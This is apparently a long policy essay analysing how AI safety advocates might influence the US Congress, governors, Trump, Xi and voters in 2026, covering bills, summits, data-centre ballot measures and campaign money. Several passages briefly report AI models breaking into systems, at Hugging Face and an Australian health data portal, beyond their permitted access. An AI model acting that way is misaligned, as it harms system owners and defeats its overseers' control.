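The Senate acted first on electricity, voting 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill on construction permits that would also protect households from the costs of powering data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It still had to consider amendments and hold a final vote. Voters notice higher electricity bills more easily than the chance of losing control of AI, and leaders in both chambers were willing to spend time on the problem of rising bills.

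Chip exports have come closest to legislation that affects frontier AI. In November, support grew in both parties for restricting chip sales to China through the annual defence bill. Members circulated revised versions of existing export bills. One of these would permanently stop China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding restrictions to the defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

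In November, as in September, a sudden event drew attention to proposals that members had already written. But Johnson opposed emergency rules on American developers and supported limits on China, which he could add to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The chip limits would slow Chinese developers rather than American ones, so they meet only part of what most safety advocates want.

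Work on safety rules continued without a vote. Whitesides, Beyer and Moran launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen House members. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. The new version would also require audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones. Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The revision could win back Democrats who rejected the first draft but lose Obernolte's support. Any Senate bill will still need some Republican votes.

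Some members want a committee devoted to AI because responsibility for it is split among several committees. Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, had raised the idea with Jeffries the week before Coxon resigned. Lau and colleagues note that by November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own areas. A single committee would make it easier to identify the people an advocate has to persuade. One senior Democrat told Solender that it would also spare staff elsewhere from learning about AI in detail. That would be efficient, but it would leave most members dependent on a few colleagues.

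On 4 December, according to CityNews, members still had no clear consensus on the core of a bill and disagreed about state laws. Nat Purser, who works on US policy at an institute that wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, was more optimistic than a year earlier. She cited a more engaged public and new state laws that put pressure on Congress.

### Did the briefings matter?

One interpretation is that the briefings achieved little until events persuaded members. Casar's letter in August, after the Hugging Face break-in but before Coxon's warning, had the support of 18 members. Five days after Liccardo's began to circulate, it had 107. The letters asked for different things, and Liccardo's gave Democrats an attractive campaign line about Congress going on holiday, but the difference in support is large. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had testified to a Senate subcommittee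 in July 2023, so Sam Silverman, a communications adviser who works on technology and politics, exaggerated in telling Hindustan Times that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. But Coxon had given up shares to speak, and he was describing his own colleagues' beliefs, which an outside advocate could only report second-hand.

Some direct persuasion may have done harm. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong added that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. But in Britain, ControlAI found that legislators would sign a statement about extinction, although colleagues had predicted that nobody would. These findings can both be true, because the British legislators who signed had first agreed to a 45-minute conversation.

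The other interpretation is that earlier work supplied the members and drafts that Congress needed when the alarm came. Three of the first four signers of Liccardo's letter had already acted on frontier AI by the summer. Trahan had co-written a bill, and in June Liccardo and Lieu had joined Obernolte and Franklin in questioning the Commerce Department's export controls on two Anthropic models (*Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, Sam Liccardo's office, 2026). Of the ten who signed Beyer's letter, at least seven had worked on AI policy before September or belonged to the House AI Caucus, which already existed by then. Unlike Luna, who could only ask for a session, these members could point to actual bills.

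That shows preparation mattered, but it doesn't show that safety advocates did the preparing. Lieu has a degree in computer science and Obernolte has a master's in artificial intelligence, so both might have led on the subject even if nobody had briefed them. The summer's incidents also prompted some of the work. And the drafts were less ready than they looked, because Democrats had already rejected an early version of the leading one.

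The evidence so far suggests that Coxon's warning led so many members to speak up that week, and that earlier work shaped what some of them asked for. It is unclear how much the briefings themselves contributed. Advocacy groups could help clarify this by comparing their meeting records with what each office did after 8 September.

Suppose advocates had briefed 60 of the 535 offices, and in the next ten days 24 of those 60 (40%) called for a law, along with 95 of the other 475 (20%). Briefed offices would have been twice as likely to act. But at the 20% rate, 12 of them would have acted without a briefing, so the briefings would account for only 12 of the 119 offices that called for a law, unless those 12 also influenced colleagues. Because advocates had reached so few offices, even very effective briefings could explain only a small part of a reaction this broad. The value of the briefings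 would have to lie in their effect on who led the reaction and what the bills contained.

The comparison would still be biased towards the briefings, since offices that accept a meeting are more interested in AI to begin with. A fairer control group would be offices that had agreed to a meeting but not yet had it when Coxon resigned. They were just as willing to listen, and would differ from the briefed offices mostly in when their meetings were scheduled. Earlier versions of the bills would help too. If a clause appeared in an advocate's proposal before a member's draft, the advocate probably had some influence, though both might have copied it from a state law.

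Opponents would read the same records differently. Cruz and David Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated his warning with nonprofits that campaign on AI risk, some of which have ties to Anthropic staff. Coxon said the decision was his own. An advocacy group with a draft bill and a list of friendly offices ready can respond within hours, but responding that quickly makes the accusation of coordination easier to believe.

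## Decisions in the hands of one leader: Sunak, Newsom, Trump and Xi

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, took up AI safety in the spring of 2023 without needing a vote in Parliament. On 29 March his ministers published a plan that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. Ten weeks later, on 7 June, he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

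On 24 May, Sunak met three heads of AI companies, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, in Downing Street. The government's statement afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed, and all three men signed the Statement on AI Risk the following week. Sunak was receptive because he had studied at Stanford, liked technology and wanted a subject on which Britain could lead after leaving the European Union.

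Sunak then gave jobs to people who were already worried. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned in April about a race to build "God-like AI", took charge of a £100 million taskforce. Ministers had announced the money mainly to help Britain build and use AI, but Hogarth turned the taskforce towards testing models for dangerous abilities. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur, prepared the summit with the diplomat Jonathan Black. None of these people had to win over backbenchers first. Critics complained that company heads had too much access and that talk of extinction distracted ministers from harms AI was already doing.

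The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, though China did not join that agreement. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

Sunak did not want a law, because he thought governments could not write sensible rules for something they did not yet understand. Without one, the institute has had to rely on companies' cooperation for access to their models. Sunak lost office in July 2024, eight months after the summit. Labour had promised binding rules on the most powerful models but has not introduced a bill. It kept the institute, under a slightly different name, and Burnham drew on a letter from the institute when he changed his emphasis in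 November 2026. The people who persuaded Sunak in 2023 therefore still had some influence on British policy two prime ministers later, through the staff he had hired.

### Biden's order, October 2023 to January 2025

Joe Biden went further than Sunak in the same week. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs and share their safety test results. He had met company heads and AI researchers that year. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, later said that the president had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and that it had added to his worries.

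The order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual sums that a chip performs. Suppose a company used 10,000 of the best chips of 2023, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

No model was known to have crossed that line when Biden signed, so the order cost developers little at first.

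Trump had promised to repeal it, and did so on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Congress had never written it into law, so Trump could end it without a vote. His officials kept the US AI Safety Institute, which Biden's government had set up, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

In both countries, the testing body outlasted the leader who set it up. Officials can find a use for a team of experts whatever they think of regulation, and neither body could forbid companies to do anything. Biden's reporting rule was a better target for repeal because it was compulsory and Republicans had campaigned against it.

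### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

In August 2024 both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. It was the strictest bill on catastrophic AI risk to reach an American governor. Gavin Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, and the legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years, so in practice the decision was his.

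Both sides appealed to Newsom. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, as did the actors' union and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote to him that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms opposed it. So did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and eight Californian Democrats in Congress, who asked him to veto it if it passed. One of the eight, Ro Khanna, was also among the members who called for a new federal regulator two years later, after Coxon's warning.

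Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored how people would use the models. At a technology conference two weeks earlier, he had also worried about a chilling effect on the industry.

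Newsom then asked three experts to help the state work out better rules: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the head of the Carnegie Endowment. Their June 2025 report favoured public disclosure, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and outside checks. Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, largely around it. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

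| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required | Required, and public |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Release of a model that could cause mass harm | Forbidden if the risk was unreasonable | Not forbidden |
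| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 based its fines on the cost of the computing power used to train a model. For the smallest models it covered, that cost was $100 million and a first fine could have reached $10 million, ten times the limit in SB 53. In SB 53, Wiener also removed the duties that could stop a company from releasing a model. The companies fought SB 53 less fiercely, and Anthropic endorsed it.

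Newsom's stated reason for the veto doesn't explain why he later signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and so also leaves out small models that might be dangerous. His stated view of the danger had not changed much either, since his veto message had already accepted the case for acting. He more likely signed because the bill had become politically easier to support. Experts he had chosen had recommended much of it, and one of them had been a prominent critic of the earlier version. With Trump in the White House, a Democrat widely expected to run for president could also present a state AI law as filling a gap that Washington had left.

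In 2026 Newsom also signed SB 813, on independent verification of AI systems, and AB 1405, on the auditors who examine them. SB 1047 had included outside checks, but Wiener dropped them from SB 53 to get that bill passed. By 2026 outside evaluators were already working inside some frontier developers, so a law on auditors required less change from the industry than it would have earlier.

Advocates spent 2024 persuading legislators, and then Newsom vetoed their bill. They needed his support, but persuading him alone would have given them only an executive order or a speech. They got a statute, SB 53, because the legislature kept sending him bills. Newsom's successor, who takes office in January 2027, cannot revoke it the way Trump revoked Biden's order. The legislature would have to repeal it, or Congress would have to override it.

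### Trump and the people who can reach him

On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon's warning, a reporter asked Trump whether he had concerns that AI could lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, according to Sanger and Volz. He said he worried about what would happen if the United States did not win the race. That week he also dismissed such warnings as a "hoax", according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026).

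Trump's answer suggests that the rivalry with China mattered more to him than the danger, so a better briefing might not have changed his mind. In November, after he had begun to accept some of the danger, he still said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the name Trump's administration now uses for all AI, including systems far short of superintelligence.

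Trump's government was divided. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails. But former officials told Sanger and Volz that colleagues who wanted to do more about safety were afraid to cross the president. Convincing such officials is little help if they are too afraid to pass the argument on to him.

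Company heads had no such difficulty. Musk remained close to Trump, and Huang attended the president's summits with Xi in Beijing in May and in Washington in September, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes. In November Huang resigned from Nvidia over an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, which China's foreign ministry called a smear. Trump in turn used his influence with Nvidia's board to bring Huang back, according to HuffPost's *CNN*, a Greek report on CNN's analysis. A president who regards a company as vital to the economy and the stock market is likely to listen when its head complains about a rule.

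Trump had taken one step on testing before September. Early in the summer, about a year and a half after revoking Biden's compulsory reports, he signed an order that let developers voluntarily submit new models for a 30-day safety review. Sanger and Volz point out that it exempted open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt and which Chinese companies release in large numbers.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

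On 25 September Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026). Four days later he met executives of six technology companies and signed the voluntary accord with them, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board supervision. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering making these terms binding.

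The accord is consistent with what Trump had said that week. It let him respond to the public alarm without restricting anyone, and it suited companies that preferred an agreement they had helped to shape. The officials who had met all summer presumably had material ready. Because the accord is voluntary, it does not oblige a company to hold back a model if its auditor objects.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said it would consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new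 'Super Intelligence'*). That gives safety advocates a route to the administration that they did not have in September, though they share it with many other groups. The Force also has to reconcile Cabinet factions that Curi describes as "fiercely divided" (2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*).

A month later the Justice Department set up a separate task force, which works with Clayton. It focuses on foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters who might exploit American AI (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). Such misuse fits the department's ordinary work. This description would not cover a model that escapes its developer's control without any criminal involved.

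The accord at least has deadlines now. Members of the government's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December, and the companies agreed to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by the end of the month. They are also to announce by then how they will stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). These are the first dates by which outsiders can tell whether the companies are keeping a promise they made to Trump.

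### "It may be too super"

Trump shifted his position again in November. On the 19th, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, at the White House, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

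The two statements are consistent, because Trump has long disliked international bodies and a bargain between two leaders leaves him in charge of the terms. Frudd reported that Trump told Fox News he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

Several things could have changed Trump's mind. Technology outages had been spreading in the United States, and he had replaced the White House cyber director because of them, according to KJZZ. His party had just lost both chambers of Congress. Xi had raised the subject with him in person twice in two months, and Trump likes Xi and wanted their meeting to succeed. Bessent had announced before the trip that the meeting would advance talks on AI, so Trump's officials had prepared for some kind of agreement. All of this happened within a few weeks, and Trump has not explained his reasons. Advocates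 of AI safety may have contributed to the public alarm, but nobody has reported that one of them changed his mind in a meeting.

### Xi and the people around him

For years Xi has talked about keeping AI under control. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen or so most senior members, that AI brought unprecedented risks, and he called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 he asked for shared international rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes. In Washington that September he urged Trump to keep the technology "under human control" (*'Under human control'*, The Business Times, 2026). He repeated the request in Shenzhen.

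Xi spoke to the Politburo in 2025 at one of its study sessions, the nearest Chinese equivalent of briefing legislators. A specialist lectures to the whole group, and then Xi speaks. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, gave the lecture on AI in 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the one in 2025. Each lecturer reached nearly everyone who matters in a single sitting. But the leadership chooses the lecturer and approves the subject, so a scientist cannot use the session to raise an unwelcome warning.

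Other scientists have standing but no formal say. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, received a letter from Xi in 2024 congratulating him on his teaching. He has signed international statements on the danger of losing control of AI. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University leads a national committee of experts on AI governance. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025, brings together universities and state-backed laboratories and is China's counterpart to the safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Foreign advocates mostly reach Chinese officials through people like these, for example at the meetings where Yao, Bengio and others have agreed on limits that AI should not cross.

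It is hard to tell how much these advisers influence Xi. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Politburo's seven-man inner circle, debates in private, and Xi dominates it. He also has his own reasons for what he says about AI. The Communist Party has spent decades controlling information and would not want a machine that nobody can control. When Xi says "human control", he may mainly mean that the party stays in control. China is also in second place, so it has more to gain from rules that slow the country in first place.

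Since 2023, China has required companies to register chatbots and similar services with the internet regulator, and to show that they have tested them, before offering them to the public. The tests deal largely with forbidden content, and a company can train a model for its own use without registering it. These rules show that Xi's government can impose duties on developers quickly when it wants to, but not that it would slow the development of a model that could give China the lead.

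### A warning channel without an agreed alarm

The US and Chinese governments had talked about AI before. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The published texts are almost identical, except that the American version refers to "super intelligence" throughout and the Chinese one to AI (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The White House said the leaders had agreed on Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording (Mint's *US-China AI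 hotline?*), a small courtesy to Trump, who cares about the name.

The dialogue's next exchange was due by November. On the 10th, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but China's account of their meeting mentioned no specific safety mechanism. It is also unclear whether officials held the promised exchange separately.

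Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. His example is an agent that breaks into websites in the other country. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there. California's SB 53 requires incident reports, but they go to the state's emergency office rather than to the diplomats who would contact Beijing. A government also cannot warn another about an incident its own companies have missed, as OpenAI at first missed the attack on Hugging Face.

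The clearest result came on 20 November, when Bessent said both leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. He said "major" military action should never be left to AI alone (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes beyond the nuclear promise of 2024, but nobody has defined "major" or "involved", so an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets could count as involved. Seven weeks before Bessent's statement, the US defence secretary had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

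Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said after the September summit that its results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. The military promise went a little further than he expected, but it does not cover how either country trains its models, which is what most people worried about loss of control want to limit.

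### How long a leader's decision lasts

Trump went from opposing regulation to announcing joint guardrails in about ten weeks, about as long as Sunak had taken to arrive at a summit. No legislature has moved that fast on AI. But the next caller, crisis or election can reverse a leader's position just as fast.

Suppose that in any given year there is a 25% chance that a leader leaves office or changes his mind. A policy that depends on him alone then has this chance of lasting four years:

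0.75⁴ ≈ 32%.

If it depends on two such leaders, and their chances of leaving or changing course are unrelated, it is:

0.75⁸ ≈ 10%.

The 25% figure is invented. It is probably too high for Xi, because China abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and he has kept using the same language about control. It may be too low for Trump, whose term ends in January 2029 and who has contradicted himself within a week. The calculation also assumes that a policy ends as soon as the leader stops supporting it, which is the assumption an advocate can influence.

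Newsom signed a bill into law, and Sunak funded a staff that his successors found useful, so in both cases the advocates' gains no longer depended on one man's attention. Trump's joint guardrails, by contrast, exist only in what he and his officials have said. Someone who wins over a leader should therefore ask at once for a bill or a budget, even a modest one, because the leader's sympathy may fade within months.

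Opponents can also reach a leader directly. When a policy depends on one person, an executive who dislikes it has to persuade only that person. A statute with 279 supporters takes longer to pass but is much harder for a company to undo through lobbying.

### Whether Washington matters without Beijing

Many people think it is pointless to persuade an American president to restrain AI while China carries on. If American developers slowed, Chinese ones could overtake them, and the most powerful systems would belong to a government that American advocates can influence even less. Trump and Bessent reason this way. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

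He also said that any AI-based attack people see comes from Chinese models. That is wrong, because American models carried out the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere. An American lead does not protect Americans from accidents at American companies. Measures against such accidents, including secure test environments and prompt incident reports, would be worth having even if China did nothing. Better security against theft would also make it harder for China to catch up.

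The objection is much stronger against a long pause. How long America could stop without being overtaken depends on the size of its lead, and the administration's own claims about that lead weaken its conclusion. Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot". Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own chips and the systems around them. If they are right, American developers could take a few months for safety and still be ahead. Amodei's estimate of a 6 to 12 month lead leaves less time, and a pause of several years would need China's agreement whichever estimate is right.

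Grace's game gives a rough idea of how much trust an agreement needs. Call the chance that the rival holds back *q*. With her invented payoffs, the expected values are:

holding back: −10 × (1 − *q*)

building: −1 × *q* − 6 × (1 − *q*) = −6 + 5*q*.

Holding back is better when −10 + 10*q* is greater than −6 + 5*q*, that is, when *q* is above 0.8. Each leader would have to be more than 80% sure that the other will hold back, even though both accept a 50% risk of disaster. Inspectors or a reliable way of measuring large training runs might create that much confidence between governments that spy on each other, but speeches about human control won't. The warning channel could be a small start if both sides use it honestly.

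Advocates in Washington can also answer that an agreement needs an American signature, and that Trump was more reluctant than Xi in the autumn of 2026. Xi asked for coordination in September and again in November, while Trump spoke against global rules. Xi's offer may be insincere, or meant to slow the country that is ahead. Only the American government can test this, by proposing something that would also burden China, such as inspections of Chinese data centres.

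Export controls on chips complicate any such offer. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department announced that shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries would need licences, because Chinese companies had been renting computing power there. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. It protects the American lead, and with it the time for safety work, so America could more safely attempt a pause alone. But it also makes a pause harder to agree with China, whose commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).

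The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". They plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and a tariff dispute could end the AI talks before either side has decided who will take the other's calls.

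## The route through voters: the US elections of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 American voters elected a new Congress, which changed who AI safety advocates have to convince. Democrats won 260 of the 435 House seats, the largest majority for either party since the 1990 elections, as Lee reported in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (2026). They have 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Two House districts in Louisiana hold runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans are favoured in both, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*.

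Some of the new members of Congress need no briefing on AI risk. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat, and so did Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and stop AI systems from designing more capable ones, according to Crowell & Moring. Electing such a person is much harder than arranging a meeting, but they then have a vote in Congress for at least two years.

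But few voters chose them because of superintelligence. The cost of living and the war with Iran had made Republicans unpopular, and the debate over AI was mostly about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run the models.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters in dozens of towns and cities decided directly whether to restrict data centres. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 measures, all but one of which went against the industry. Other counts run as high as 47, with similar results. The one town that voted in the industry's favour was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand residents, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

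Nearly half of the measures were in Ohio. Sunbury banned large data centres with 79% of the vote, and Perry approved restrictions with 87% (WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026). Voters in Piqua banned data centres and also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one for Meta a year earlier (WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*). But Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead, so many of these votes came too late to stop the projects that prompted them.

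Fear of voters also changed the position of at least one important decider before the election. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew in 2026, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The consumer group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and Texas shut down its automatic permit system. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Abbott still lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who said his pause was "in name only" and promised a moratorium.

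### What voters were angry about

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring describe the combined 56% as voters influenced by AI and data centres, but Nazzaro and Frazin report that the answers were about data centres, so the figure doesn't show that most voters were thinking about losing control of AI.

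It also doesn't show that data centres decided many votes. A voter can call several issues major, and in an NBC poll in October only 3% named data centres as the most important issue facing the country. According to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Perhaps the subject won few votes because Republican candidates had turned against data centres too, or perhaps Democrats in difficult races were more likely to raise it.

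Some evidence supports the other side. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans (PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026)). A survey of 1,000 adults in August found that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after the researchers allowed for party and ideology. But people who disliked Trump for other reasons may have come to dislike the data centres he praised.

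When the same survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, the researchers report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, a category that includes much milder worries than extinction. In Ohio, WVXU's reporter heard most about electricity bills. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres also stood for people's fear of losing their jobs to AI.

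Many Americans do want AI to slow down. In September, 64% said it was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll reported by CityNews. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause developing advanced AI until Congress passed rules, while 32% wanted them to continue (UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*). These answers are closer to what safety advocates want, but neither question covered why people wanted a slower pace or how much they would give up for it.

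A politician who wants to calm anger about electricity can make data centres pay for their own power, as a House bill from Greg Landsman of Ohio would. Suppose electricity is 5% of a developer's costs and the bill raises its price by half:

0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5% on total costs.

The developer would probably pay and train the same model. Anger about jobs leads to proposals such as Senator Mark Warner's fund for retraining workers, which wouldn't change the model either. A city's ban on data centres may only move them to the next county.

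A moratorium on building data centres across several large states, by contrast, could slow AI whatever its supporters' reasons. Developers need computing power and would have trouble replacing that much of it quickly. But the moratorium would not require anyone to test a model, and companies could build abroad, where American inspectors would have less access. Some politicians are trying to connect opposition to data centres with concern about AI risk. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and also called for a pause on AI development.

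### Money for and against regulation

Two networks of political committees spent heavily to influence AI regulation. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's organisation raised before the election, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Leading the Future's donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

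| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

The totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published before two of Leading the Future's races had results. The totals don't show that Leading the Future's money worked better, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help.

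The clearest contest was the June primary for a House seat in Manhattan, which Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost 35% to 39%. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Advertising wasn't the only thing that affected the result, but Public First spent almost twice as much as its rival and still couldn't get a candidate with an unusually strong record on AI safety elected.

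Leading the Future also lost support by defeating Bores. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million, as much as he had already given that year. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

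Winning candidates don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. However, Kalla and Broockman found that donations make it easier to meet senior people in Congress, and Leading the Future can use that access to help stop bills.

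### How many votes the new Congress lacks

Suppose every Democrat supports a bill to regulate frontier AI. With 260 representatives and 56 senators, the party would need these additional votes:

| Task | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Send the bill to the president | None (42 votes to spare) | 60 − 56 = 4 |
| Override a veto | 290 − 260 = 30 | 67 − 56 = 11 |

If Trump would sign, advocates have to convince only five people outside the Democratic Party: four senators and Trump. If he wouldn't, they have to convince 41 Republicans in Congress. A federal law usually requires the agreement of 279 deciders, and these numbers are far smaller only because they assume that the Democrats already agree.

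Democrats don't agree on AI regulation. Jimmy Panetta of California, whom Leading the Future supported with nearly $600,000, wants a federal law that preserves "American innovation and competitiveness". Democrats also disagree about overriding state laws, as they did when they rejected the first draft of the FRONTIER Act. In the House, a bill could pass even if 42 Democrats voted against it. Michele Swers, a political scientist at Georgetown University, told Lee that small groups have a lot of influence when majorities are narrow, so they should have less in this Congress. In the Senate, however, a bill's supporters need one more Republican for each Democrat who opposes it.

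Democrats may be able to win over the four Republican senators they would need to break a filibuster. Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have already introduced AI bills of their own. Democrats could also abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto the bill. To override him, they would need 11 Republican senators, a quarter of the party's total, and about one in six of its representatives to defy a president from their own party on a subject he cares about.

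### What can pass despite a veto

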